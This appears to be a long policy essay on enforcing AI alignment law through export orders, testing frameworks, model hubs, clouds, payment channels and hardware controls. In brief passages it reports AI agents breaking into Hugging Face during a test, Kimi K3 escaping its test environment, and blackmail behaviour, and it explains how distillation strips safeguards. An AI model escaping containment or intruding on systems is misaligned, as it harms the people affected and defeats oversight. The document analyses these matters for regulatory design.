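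Export law is a poor basis for a rule on alignment, even if the courts accept the department's reading, because it restricts only foreigners. Americans lost access to Fable only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. A company that checked its users' citizenship could obey an identical order and still serve an unaligned model to Americans. Congress could instead forbid companies to give anyone access to a model that has failed the required tests, which would also avoid the question of whether showing a user a model's answer counts as an export.

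### Where customers could go

On 13 June, the day after the order, the Chinese company Z.AI released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use and alter it. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call this the market's response. They add that Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model a day later, and that the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a system as free of "the risk of export controls". Z.AI can't have built a model overnight, so the order better explains how the company marketed GLM-5.2 than why the model exists. But customers who wanted a replacement had a good one available. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of leading American models, at roughly a fifth of the price.

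It is harder to say how many customers moved. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite OpenRouter figures showing that Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of the traffic among its top models in 2026. That rise began some eighteen months before the order, so most of it probably had other causes. OpenRouter's customers have also chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they may leave sooner than a bank with a long contract would. The R Street Institute asserts that restrictions on American models merely send users elsewhere, but it offers no usage figures for the eighteen days of the outage.

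A regulator could find out by comparing which models Fable's former customers used before 12 June, during the outage and a month after the model returned. Some presumably switched to Opus 4.8. Switching to that or to another American company's hosted model would not undermine an alignment law that covered those models too. Only customers who moved to an uncovered model would count as leakage. The June order was unusually likely to cause displacement because it singled out one company, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models.

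Some of the damage may come later and be hard to measure. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that foreign governments and businesses have learned they can lose access to American AI overnight, and that the rational response is to look for alternatives. Their argument seems right for the June order, which came without warning or published reasons. A predictable law may not have the same effect, because customers already accept that regulators can ground an aircraft or recall a drug.

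### Distillation

A hosted model's answers leave the server even though its weights do not. In distillation, another developer sends the model a large number of questions, collects the replies, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new model, called the student, may have a quite different architecture from the original, called the teacher. The student learns some of the teacher's abilities with much less computing than it would take to develop them from scratch.

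Safeguards don't reliably pass from teacher to student along with abilities. The student's developer chooses which answers to train on and can leave out every refusal. Filters run on the teacher's server and aren't copied to the student. The student may still pick up some of the teacher's habits, as in the Google DeepMind work on blackmail, but which ones is hard to predict. A regulator who has certified the teacher therefore knows very little about the student. If the developer then publishes the student's weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, the hosted model's abilities are in a file that nobody can recall.

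The White House alleges that Moonshot distilled Fable to make K3. If so, Moonshot worked quickly. Excluding the outage, the public had been able to use Fable 5 for less than three weeks when Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July.

In July Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that Chinese companies use distillation on an industrial scale to build much better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow. He thinks it can bring them to within a few months of the American frontier, but not let them match or pass it. Anthropic loses money to such competitors, so his estimate deserves some caution. If he is right, a law could keep a dangerous ability on servers it can control for only a few months.

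Operators can make distillation harder by verifying who their customers are, limiting how much each one uses, and withholding the reasoning that a model writes out before answering, which is valuable training material. But limits on each account are easy to evade. A laboratory that wants a million answers and controls 10,000 accounts needs only 100 from each, and many ordinary customers ask for more than that. The operator therefore has to look for accounts that behave alike, which means keeping records of what customers send. Anthropic already required customer data for Fable to be kept for 30 days to help it investigate jailbreaks, and says the policy has lost it goodwill among customers.

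These measures can slow a competitor but are unlikely to stop one with money and patience. Amodei asks for government action to deter large distillation operations. On this he agrees with the companies that signed July's open letter defending open weights, which wanted targeted legal and commercial remedies for distillation. A law against distillation would bind American firms and anyone who needs to do business with them, but it would have less force against a laboratory whose government approves of the practice.

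Other developers may also reproduce an ability without access to the hosted model. In April, Anthropic announced that an earlier Mythos model could find serious flaws in widely used software, and restricted it to selected partners. R Street Institute reports that two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, then got comparable results on the same programs by running older open-weight models together. The firms had some help from knowing that those programs were worth searching. But the restriction gave defenders at most a few weeks' lead over anyone who thought to try the same thing.

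### The federal testing framework

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that told agencies to write a voluntary framework for examining models on their developers' servers. Under the framework, companies could give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security points out that the administration would have needed statutory authority to create one lawfully, and that the order invoked none.

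Officials finished the framework in August and kept it secret. People briefed on it told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. While the government reviews a model, the company must limit its own employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, and the tests used to decide this may be classified. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, as *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted.

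It is doubtful that companies are free to decline. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners, and it waited until July for approval of a general release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the treatment of Anthropic had shown every other company what could happen if it refused. Kessler's remark about the tools at his disposal supports that reading. The administration thus has much of the power of a licensing scheme without the published rules that would let a company contest a decision.

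The August framework leaves out open-weight models. The government could test them in the same way as closed models, because their developers also hold every copy before release. Like the Biden administration's export framework, the August framework covers only models that a company could later withdraw. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told the industry in August that they might extend the framework to open models.

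There is also little sign that the framework tests alignment. The executive order concerns a benchmark for advanced cyber abilities, which measures what a model can do when asked. A model could pass because it is mediocre at hacking and still deceive its users. Even so, NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* fairly argues that a government able to measure dangerous abilities has built part of what a compulsory scheme would need. Alignment tests would benefit just as much from secure access for testers and from staff with relevant experience.

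### Amodei's proposal and Sacks's objection

Shortly before the June order, Amodei published an essay calling for a compulsory scheme that would let the government block a leading model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with protection against political favouritism. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed legislation that goes further. Leading laboratories would have to assess risks, submit to outside tests and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

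For a law on alignment, the most useful part of the proposal is that it applies before release. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during a test, which a rule that began with deployment would not have covered. The proposal would also require the kind of inside access that METR's investigators had at OpenAI.

Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that Sacks dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", in which established companies shape rules to suit themselves. The worry is reasonable. Fortune quotes a source who said that only a handful of companies were present when officials presented the August framework, and smaller and open-source laboratories fear that such rules will entrench closed models. Evaluations and waiting periods are also a proportionately greater burden on a small company than on a large one.

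But the objection is about who writes the rules and who has to follow them, and a legislature can deal with much of that. It could publish the thresholds, pay for the tests and exempt models well below the frontier. In July Amodei praised industry proposals that would entirely exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Sacks had defended the June order as a last resort, so he evidently accepts that the government should sometimes stop a model. Without a statute, officials decide in private when to do so, and the companies with the best access to them have the most influence, which is the problem Sacks complains of.

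### A standard for when to stop a model

The June order showed that the government can stop a hosted model, but not when it should. It did not explain the security concern in any detail. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) what evidence the department had relied on, whether unrestricted models had the same ability, and what would have to happen before it lifted the controls. Kessler later told the House committee that officials had evaluated the model's risks, and that letters like the June order do not need the review by other departments that licence applications get.

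Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much more a jailbreak lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how much work an attacker would still have to do, and how easily others could find the technique. The Amazon technique would score very low on the first count by Anthropic's account, since weaker models could do the same, but high by Sacks's. With such a scale, the two sides would at least have known what to measure, but they would still have needed someone independent to do it.

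A law on alignment would need its own version, since a misaligned model can do harm even if nobody tries to bypass its safeguards. The table compares the June order with a possible power to stop models for misalignment.

| | The order of June 2026 | A stop order for misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Risk from a jailbreak, with no published threshold | Misbehaviour in official tests or real use, above a published rate or severity |
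| Who loses access | Foreign nationals; in practice, everyone | Every user of the faulty version, while an earlier approved version keeps running |
| Evidence given to the company | An account by word of mouth of one technique | Test results and incident records, on the day of the order |
| Condition for return | None published | The corrected model passes new tests that the developer has not seen |
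| Review | None by other departments; a customer had to sue | A judge hears the case within days, while the faulty version stays off |

The threshold is the hardest entry to fill in. Anthropic argued in June that if a single narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no company could release anything, because every safeguard in use has such a weakness. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) likewise considers a model that nobody can misuse unattainable for now. A model that never misbehaves is surely unattainable for now too.

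When an operator withdraws a model, most of its users will go back to the previous version or switch to a competitor's, so stopping the model reduces harm only if it is worse than what they will use instead. A workable threshold could therefore be a comparison, in which the regulator runs both models on the same secret tests and orders a stop if the new one does clearly worse. The regulator would also need a fixed limit for the gravest behaviour, such as an agent breaking into other people's computers. Otherwise, each version could be slightly worse than the last without any being bad enough to stop.

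## Using hubs, clouds, app stores and payments

Once a developer has published a model's weights, no government can switch the model off everywhere. But a government can still act on intermediaries, the companies through which most people find, download, run or pay for software. It can order a hub to remove the file, a cloud company to stop running the model, an app store to drop an app built on it, or a card company to stop handling the seller's payments. This takes far fewer orders than pursuing every user would, and regulators can find these companies, which have money to lose. How well this works depends mainly on how easily users can find another company to do the same job.

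### Napster and its successors

Napster, which appeared in June 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers. When a user logged in, the program sent a list of the songs on that user's hard drive to Napster's servers, which added it to a central index. Users searched the index for a song and then downloaded the file directly from another user's computer.

Record companies sued Napster that December. In February 2001, when about 26 million people were using the service, the Ninth Circuit found that Napster was probably liable. It knew about infringing files and could have kept them out of its index. The trial judge then ordered Napster to block the songs the record companies named. Napster filtered by file name, so users misspelled band names to get around it. In July the judge told Napster to stay offline until its filtering worked completely, and it never reopened as a free exchange.

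The court could do this because one company ran the index. Kazaa, released the same year, spread its index across its users' computers, so there was no central server to shut down. By May 2003 people had downloaded Kazaa 230 million times, a record for any program. The industry turned to suing the makers of these programs, which led to a 2005 Supreme Court ruling on their liability. BitTorrent, also released in 2001, cuts a file into pieces that downloaders pass on to one another, and a short link is enough to start a download.

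Hugging Face is a better target than Napster was, because it stores the models as well as an index of them. But developers can distribute models without it. Mistral, a French company, published its first model in September 2023 by posting a BitTorrent link on social media.

### Blocking one site and blocking many

British courts can order internet providers to block websites that infringe copyright. They ordered blocks on one famous site in 2012 and on much larger groups of sites in 2013 and 2014. Brett Danaher and colleagues studied the effects using browsing records from a panel of British internet users. They compared people who had often visited the blocked sites with people who had rarely or never visited them, before and after each order. Other changes, such as a popular new series on Netflix, should affect both groups, so the difference in how the groups' behavior changed gives an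 estimate of the blocks' effect.

| Date | Sites blocked | Piracy among users of the blocked sites | Legal viewing by the same users |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | The Pirate Bay | Little change overall; they moved to other pirate sites, to copies of the Pirate Bay, or to VPNs, which disguise a user's location | No measurable increase |
| October and November 2013 | 19 | A meaningful fall | Use of paid streaming up 12 percent on average |
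| November 2014 | 53 | Visits to the blocked sites down 90 percent, total piracy down 22 percent | Visits to paid streaming up 6 percent, videos watched on free sites with advertising up 10 percent |

In 2013 the heaviest users of the blocked sites increased their paid streaming by 23.6 percent and the lightest by only 3.5 percent, as one would expect if the blocks caused the change. People who lost only the Pirate Bay could find a substitute with one search, but blocking 19 sites also cut off many of the familiar substitutes, and some people then found it less trouble to subscribe.

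Even after the largest round of blocks, the affected users still pirated 78 percent as much as before. They hardly increased their use of other pirate sites, so the blocked sites had evidently supplied only about a quarter of their piracy. The studies covered a fairly short time after each order, and people may find new sites later. The research centre that produced them, at Carnegie Mellon University, took money from the film industry's trade association. That is a reason for some caution, although the studios are unlikely to have welcomed the finding that their first block failed.

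A regulator who wants to remove an unaligned model should therefore approach all the main hubs in the same week. Removing it from one hub at a time would probably repeat the experience of 2012. The British users could also switch to Netflix. Fewer people will switch from an altered model if the only alternative refuses half of what they ask.

A 22 percent fall would be a good result against models that flatter or defraud their users, but almost useless against a model that could help a single person make a pathogen.

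### The TikTok law

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that relied almost entirely on intermediaries. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act gave ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, until 19 January 2025 to sell its American business. If it did not sell, app stores could no longer distribute or update TikTok in the United States, and other companies could no longer host it there. The Act put no duty on users. A company that broke it faced a penalty of up to $5,000 for each American who used the app as a result. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum was $850 billion.

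Congress had reason to write a new statute, because the emergency economic powers that the first Trump administration used to try to restrict TikTok in 2020 do not extend to informational materials. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, notes that courts relied on this exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions, and expects it to hinder any attempt to ban a free model file under the same powers.

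The Supreme Court upheld the 2024 Act on 17 January 2025. The next evening, before the government had fined anyone, TikTok cut off its American users, and Apple and Google removed the app from their stores. TikTok restored service about half a day later because President-elect Donald Trump had promised to delay the ban. On 20 January he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the Act for 75 days. Apple and Google did not restore the app until 13 February, after the attorney general had assured them in writing that they would not face penalties.

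Trump extended the delay four times, although the Act allowed a single extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well advanced. In January 2026, a year after the deadline, a joint venture in which ByteDance kept just under 20 percent took over the American TikTok app.

The Act led Apple and Google to remove TikTok from their app stores overnight, but then had little visible effect for a year. The companies had obeyed to avoid penalties, which only the US attorney general could sue to collect. Once the attorney general promised not to sue, they gained nothing by obeying. The threat of penalties may still have helped bring about the sale. A law on aligned AI could make this kind of lapse less likely by letting state attorneys general sue as well, and by specifying who may postpone enforcement and for how long.

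In the week before the deadline, many users downloaded Xiaohongshu, another Chinese social app, making it the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. The Act let the president add other apps to the ban, but he had not added Xiaohongshu.

The TikTok case is a good guide to AI phone apps that send users' requests to a model on a server, but a poor one to downloaded weights. TikTok stayed on people's phones in January 2025 but stopped working once its servers stopped responding, and any app gets worse if nobody can update it. A downloaded model needs neither servers nor updates, so removing it from a store keeps new users from getting it there but doesn't affect existing ones.

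App stores also need someone to monitor them. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found 47 apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's that could undress people in photographs. Both companies' rules already prohibited such sexual apps. Apple removed 28 of the apps after the group contacted it.

### What a hub can check

A legislature could give hubs a list of forbidden models or a list of permitted ones. A hub can easily look up forbidden models by their hashes, but changing a single weight gives the file a new hash. A list of permitted models avoids this problem, because a hub can refuse any model without a certificate. However, it would also stop most ordinary sharing on hubs, since hardly any of the hundreds of thousands of small modified models would ever be certified.

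Only 249 models account for 80 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, so a compromise may work. A hub could let people upload freely and ask for a certificate only once a model passes, for example, 10,000 downloads in a month. This would cover most use at a small fraction of the cost of certifying every model. It would not prevent harm by a dangerous model's first ten users, so the most capable models would need a certificate before anyone uploads them.

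California has already passed a law that places a duty on hubs, though it concerns a much simpler property than alignment. The AI Transparency Act requires developers of popular image, video and audio generators to mark what their systems produce. The marks include a hidden one and, as Mayer Brown (2025) explains, a visible one that users can choose to add. The California Senate Judiciary Committee describes them as "permanent or difficult to remove". According to the National Law Review, the first duties took effect on 2 August 2026, and others follow in 2027 and 2028.

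An amending law, AB 853, extends the Act to hubs from 1 January 2027. The text in AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) defines a hosting platform as a website or app from which a California resident can download the source code or weights of a generative AI system, whether or not the platform charges. Such a platform "shall not knowingly make available" a system that does not place the required disclosures. The state's attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for a penalty of $5,000 per violation.

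The Act is unclear in several places. It defines a "GenAI hosting platform" but places the duty on a "GenAI system hosting platform", which a court will presumably take to mean the same thing. It counts each day as a separate violation for developers, large online platforms and camera makers, but does not list hubs. A hub that spent a year offering a model that does not mark its output might therefore owe only $5,000, unless a court counted each download as a violation. It is also unclear whether hubs must remove small developers' systems. Only developers of systems with more than a million monthly users must mark content, so a hub might be barred from offering a generator that a hobbyist had lawfully made without marking.

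The word "knowingly" matters most for a law on alignment, because it means that a hub does not have to inspect every upload but becomes responsible once it knows about a fault. Anyone can show a hub that a picture has no mark, but showing that a model is misaligned takes a set of tests and often an argument about what they prove, and the hub has an incentive to say it is unconvinced. The law could avoid this dispute by requiring the regulator to publish a register of models that have failed, and by treating a hub as knowing about any failure that has been on the register for a day.

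### Clouds and inference providers

Most people who use a very large open-weight model send requests to an inference provider, a company that runs models for others, instead of downloading the model themselves. Seven such companies offered Kimi K3 on its first day. Inference providers choose which models to offer, so a rule that they may offer only certified ones is easy to follow. It is also easy to check, since an inspector could open an account and see which models are available.

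Cloud companies that rent out bare machines know much less, because the customer installs whatever it likes and the company does not normally look inside. The company can still find out who the customer is. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the American rules of November 2026 make overseas data centres check who owns their customers. A similar rule could require a cloud company to ask each large customer which models it runs and to keep the answer. A dishonest customer would lie, but a prosecutor could then use the false statement against it.

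Tools that act on a foreign developer, such as the Entity List, do less than one might expect. Stout notes that a listing restricts exports to the listed company but does not prevent an American from downloading a publicly available model. Stout thinks measures aimed at services and transactions are the most likely to survive in court. One precedent is the ban on Kaspersky, the Russian maker of antivirus software. In 2024 the Commerce Department prohibited it from selling to Americans or updating their copies. Unlike model weights, antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates.

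Stout also argues that companies providing access to models can often prevent abuse more cheaply than anyone else, because they see account sign-ups, payments and patterns of use. Anthropic, for example, found that three Chinese laboratories had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, or about 670 exchanges per account.

A watchful provider may lose its worst customers to a less watchful one. Zhou reports that after Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation, it asked other American providers and cloud platforms to do the same, because otherwise the activity would move to them. Customers would also move if a certificate rule covered Amazon but not its smaller competitors. If the rule covered every American provider, customers could still buy access from Moonshot itself or from a host in Singapore. To cover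 those purchases, a law would also have to forbid American businesses to use uncertified models, wherever the servers are.

The large cloud companies are unlikely to welcome any of this. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the July letter in favour of open weights within days, according to Caixin Global (2026). They would presumably obey a statute, as Apple and Google did in January 2025. But a regulator would depend on them to find out what their customers run, and they would help more with a narrow rule that they consider reasonable.

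### Cutting off payments

The case for using payments comes largely from research on spam. In 2011 a team that included Kirill Levchenko bought goods advertised in junk email and traced where the money went. The sellers used huge numbers of websites and hijacked computers, all easy to replace. But a few banks handled the payments for 95 percent of the advertised medicines, counterfeit goods and software. A seller that lost its bank could take weeks to find another.

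Something similar has happened to altered AI models that produce images. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models made to imitate particular people, 96 percent of them women. Users had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since late 2022. Many were on Civitai, a website for sharing image models. In May 2025 Civitai lost its card processor, which objected to explicit AI images. Within days Civitai banned models of real people, saying it had to do so to keep talking to possible new processors. New laws against such images were also on the way, so payments were probably not the only reason for the ban.

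Users then copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, as the technology site 404 Media reported that July. If the two counts are comparable, displacement undid part of the ban's effect, and most of the models became harder to find. (The ban would have done better if both sites had acted together, as in Britain in 2013.)

Payment pressure reached small image models, which size thresholds miss. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a 2024 US government report, notes that people make abusive sexual images with models far smaller than 10 billion weights, the minimum in the report's definition of a powerful model. But payment pressure works only on people who need to be paid. Civitai was exposed to it because it had bills and subscribers, but someone who uploads altered weights for free has no payments to cut off. A rule on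 payments therefore suits services that sell access to an unaligned model, but it would not affect most free downloads.

### Government purchasing

A government can also refuse to buy software that contains an uncertified model. One person familiar with the American discussions told Axios that purchasing rules and pressure on companies were "slower and more durable" than a ban. According to Zhou, two proposals before Congress in October 2026 take this approach to Chinese models. H.R. 10670 would bar federal agencies from buying or using them, and from buying any software built on them, with exceptions such as security research. A section of the Senate's defence bill would require the Pentagon to stop using models from ten or more named companies, including Moonshot.

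The Senate text also covers derivative models, meaning those substantially derived from a listed one by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. This deals with suppliers who rename a slightly altered copy. A contractor can usually say which weights it started from. Distillation is much harder to establish, because a supplier may not know whether some of its training data came from a Chinese model's answers. An alignment law needs such a definition less, since it could require a test of whatever model the supplier delivers.

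American agencies have bought encryption on similar terms for decades. They must choose products that have passed a test programme called FIPS 140, and suppliers submit their products because the government is a large customer. Many private buyers now ask for the certificate too. Each certificate covers only one exact version of a product, so a supplier that repairs a security flaw may wait months for a new certificate. In the meantime, an agency has to choose between a certified product with a known flaw and a repaired one without a certificate. Certificates for AI models would cause the same problem unless small corrections could be retested quickly.

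### Whether a ban could be enforced

In the summer of 2026, writers on open-weight models disagreed over whether any of these channels would make a ban effective. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks banning open models as a class would be a terrible idea but wants to ban those that fail a safety review. MacCarthy argues that users would have to get a forbidden model from a site like Hugging Face or run it on the servers of a company like Amazon, and that an American ban can cover both. The ban would push such models underground, and ordinary companies would avoid them just as they avoid buying stolen card numbers. MacCarthy adds that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse material, even though some criminals will always have them.

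Dario Amodei had taken a different view two weeks earlier, in the July statement that Anthropic published. He wrote that a proposal to stop American businesses from using Chinese open weights would do nothing about attacks, "because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes and disagrees with, says that people share published weights around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. According to The Week's *AI*, a coalition of about 200 smaller technology companies also told the administration that restrictions would weaken American start-ups without stopping the spread.

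Much of this disagreement arises because they have different users in mind. The start-ups are talking about themselves, and they oppose a ban because they expect to obey it, so their evidence supports MacCarthy on this point. Amodei's remark concerns people who misuse a model on purpose, but the same passage of his statement warns that powerful models may have serious alignment problems. Businesses like these start-ups matter a great deal for a law on alignment, because a misaligned model can do damage while working for an honest company. MacCarthy mentions that security researchers reported Kimi K3 breaking out of its test environment, which could happen without anyone acting maliciously.

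People who want a chatbot without refusals but have no particular crime in mind resemble the visitors to British pirate sites. Some, but not all, would give up if the main sources disappeared at the same time. MacCarthy's comparison with copyright fits better here than the one with guns because models, unlike guns, can be copied quickly.

Amodei and Peng are right about determined attackers, at least those for whom a small model is enough. An 8-billion-weight model can spread in "minutes", but K3 takes longer, and an attacker who has to rent a server large enough to run it leaves a trail. MacCarthy reports that a Chinese open-weight model without its safeguards answered a researcher who asked how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. If its answers were good enough to act on, a regulator could not rely on hubs and clouds to prevent the harm, because an attacker would need only one saved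 copy.

Nobody in the dispute thinks that American intermediaries can control users abroad. MacCarthy calls this the real enforcement problem and hopes to solve it by agreement with China, using access to the American market as leverage. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* likewise proposes requiring every model sold in the United States to pass safety tests. Amodei says that testing would have to be global to be effective. The need for international cooperation is greater than in 2024, when NTIA warned that risks would persist if other countries did not restrict weights. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. It cites a British government estimate that the best open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability.

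### Choosing a channel

A drafter should start with the channel that carries most of the use in question, then ask who could replace it and what happens when the regulator is wrong.

| Channel | Use that it mainly carries | Where users could go instead | Cost of a wrongful removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs | Models small enough for people to run themselves | Other hubs, BitTorrent, copies they already have | Researchers and firms lose the file and whatever they meant to build on it |
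| Inference providers and clouds | The largest models | Foreign providers, their own servers | Every product that relies on the model stops at once |
| App stores | Phone apps for the general public | Websites, and direct installation on Android | The developer gets no new customers until the store relents |
| Payments | Services that sell access or images | Cryptocurrency, free services | The site loses its income and may drop lawful material to get it back |
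| Government purchasing | Agencies and their contractors | Nowhere, for that work | The supplier loses one large customer |

For K3, this suggests targeting inference providers, because so few people can run the model themselves. For a small altered model, it suggests targeting all the hubs at once and expecting only a modest effect. A regulator can test its guess about substitutes by watching the other hubs and providers for a month after the first removal, as Danaher and colleagues did with the pirate sites that stayed open.

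Intermediaries tend to remove too much, because they can be penalized for leaving something up but usually not for taking it down. In October 2020 GitHub removed youtube-dl, a program for downloading online videos, after a complaint from the American record industry, and restored it 24 days later after deciding the complaint was unfounded. Italy's anti-piracy system, which gives internet providers 30 minutes to block an address, cut off part of Google Drive for several hours in October 2024. In July 2025 the games site itch.io hid all its adult games, including lawful ones, from search while it tried to satisfy payment companies.

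Suppose a hub holds 200,000 text models, 2 percent of them are unaligned, and an automatic test catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. If the hub removed every flagged model, it would remove 3,600 unaligned models and 9,800 harmless ones, so nearly three-quarters of its removals would be mistakes. If it tested only the 249 most downloaded models, with the same error rates, it would wrongly flag about 12. A regulator could have people examine each flagged model in that group before the hub removed it, and could give the uploader of any other model a hearing within days of its removal.

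## Using hardware

Removing a model from hubs and clouds leaves the copies that people have already downloaded, but those copies do nothing until somebody loads them into a computer. If that computer has to be a rare and expensive one, a government could regulate the computer instead of the file. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. Training or running a large model takes accelerators.
2. Accelerators are physical objects, so nobody can duplicate them the way people duplicate a file.
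3. Only a few firms can make them, so a government can reach nearly every maker.
4. A rule about who may buy accelerators, where they may go or what they may run therefore also covers models that people can copy freely.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues made this case at length in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They point out that big data centres are easy to detect, that sellers can refuse to supply chips, and that officials can measure computing power. They admit that some of their enforcement ideas still need basic research, and the 19 co-authors disagree about which would be desirable.

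Few firms can make accelerators. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that most production depends on the Taiwanese company TSMC. Only the Dutch company ASML makes one of the key machines, which weighs 200 tons. By the supplement's estimate, even an advanced country would need more than a decade to replicate this supply chain. Training is also hard to hide. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 chips, and satellites can find the data centres that hold that many.

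The weak point is running a finished model, which takes far fewer chips than training one.

### How much hardware a model needs

To run quickly, a model's weights have to fit in the memory of the accelerators. Engineers also call the weights parameters, and the memory they need is

bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A trillion parameters at 4 bits each need 500 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common accelerator, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone take seven H100s.

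| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits each | 80 GB accelerators for the weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model of a trillion parameters | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 22 billion | 11 GB | None, because a gaming graphics card is enough |

Moonshot's file for K3 is 1.56 terabytes. Holding it in memory takes 20 H100 accelerators, and users' requests need some memory as well. The supplement puts the price of an H100 at around $30,000 in mid-2025, so 20 would have cost about $600,000. A company or a well-funded criminal group could pay that, but few hobbyists could.

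Someone patient could run a model without accelerators. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page, the model uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, which fill 52 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Reading them from an ordinary fast drive at 7 gigabytes a second would take about seven seconds per token, or about two hours for 1,000 tokens. That is far too slow for a chat service, but perhaps not for a person who needs one dangerous answer. A server with enough ordinary memory to hold the weights would be much faster.

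Frontier abilities also become available on cheaper machines. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the real delay may be somewhat longer. For open-weight models of any size, Epoch AI puts the average delay since January 2026 at four months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that the most advanced open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the frontier.

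A hardware rule can therefore cover the training of leading models and any service that runs a very large model for many customers. It does little to control a small model, or a large one that someone runs slowly for one purpose.

### The Clipper chip

Most hardware rules also need a device to go on obeying the rule after its owner takes it home. The US government tried to arrange this for telephones in the 1990s. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted calls. Officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so they persuaded the company to switch to a new government chip called Clipper, which they made public in April 1993. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, later described the system, which gave the government a way to recover every key. Engineers call this key escrow. As Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, explains, it worked like this:

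1. Each chip had a serial number and its own secret key. Two agencies each held one share of that key, and neither share was any use without the other.
2. For each call, the two telephones agreed on a fresh 80-bit session key, which encrypted the conversation.
3. The chip then sent a 128-bit field ahead of the conversation. This contained the 32-bit serial number, the session key encrypted with the chip's own key, and a 16-bit checksum, a number computed from the other data to reveal errors. A further key, common to all the chips, encrypted the whole field.
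4. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call unless the checksum was right.
5. Police with a warrant could record the call, read the serial number, get both shares from the agencies, and so recover the session key.

Blaze found the flaw in the fourth step. The receiving chip did not hold the other chip's secret key, so it could not confirm that the field contained the real session key. It could only test the 16-bit checksum, which had 65,536 possible values. A caller could try random fields until one passed, which took about 65,536 attempts, and then talk over strong encryption that the government could not open. Blaze did this without breaking into the chip. In its reply, NIST (1994), the federal standards agency, maintained that the system met its basic design objective and stressed that private users could adopt it "on a strictly voluntary basis".

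Few people bought AT&T's Clipper telephone device, which cost over $1,000 at a time when software could increasingly encrypt a message for almost nothing. Buyers also had to trust a secret cipher and a government database of keys that spies would want to steal. AT&T was the only company that made a full Clipper product, and Blaze thinks the scheme would have failed even without the flaw. An accelerator that ran only approved models would have the same trouble finding buyers if unrestricted ones were also on sale, so the rule would have to apply to every maker.

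### The broadcast flag

In November 2003 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) made a rule for every manufacturer of digital television receivers. Broadcasters could add a code, the broadcast flag, to a programme. The rule required any receiver manufactured from 1 July 2005 to recognise the flag and prevent the owner from redistributing the programme, for example over the internet. Film studios had argued that without such protection they would keep their best material for pay television.

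Thousands of people wrote to object. Libraries and consumer groups then sued. One of their examples was a university library that put short clips of a Spanish-language talk show online for distance-learning students. Nobody disputed that this was lawful, but the flag would probably have stopped it.

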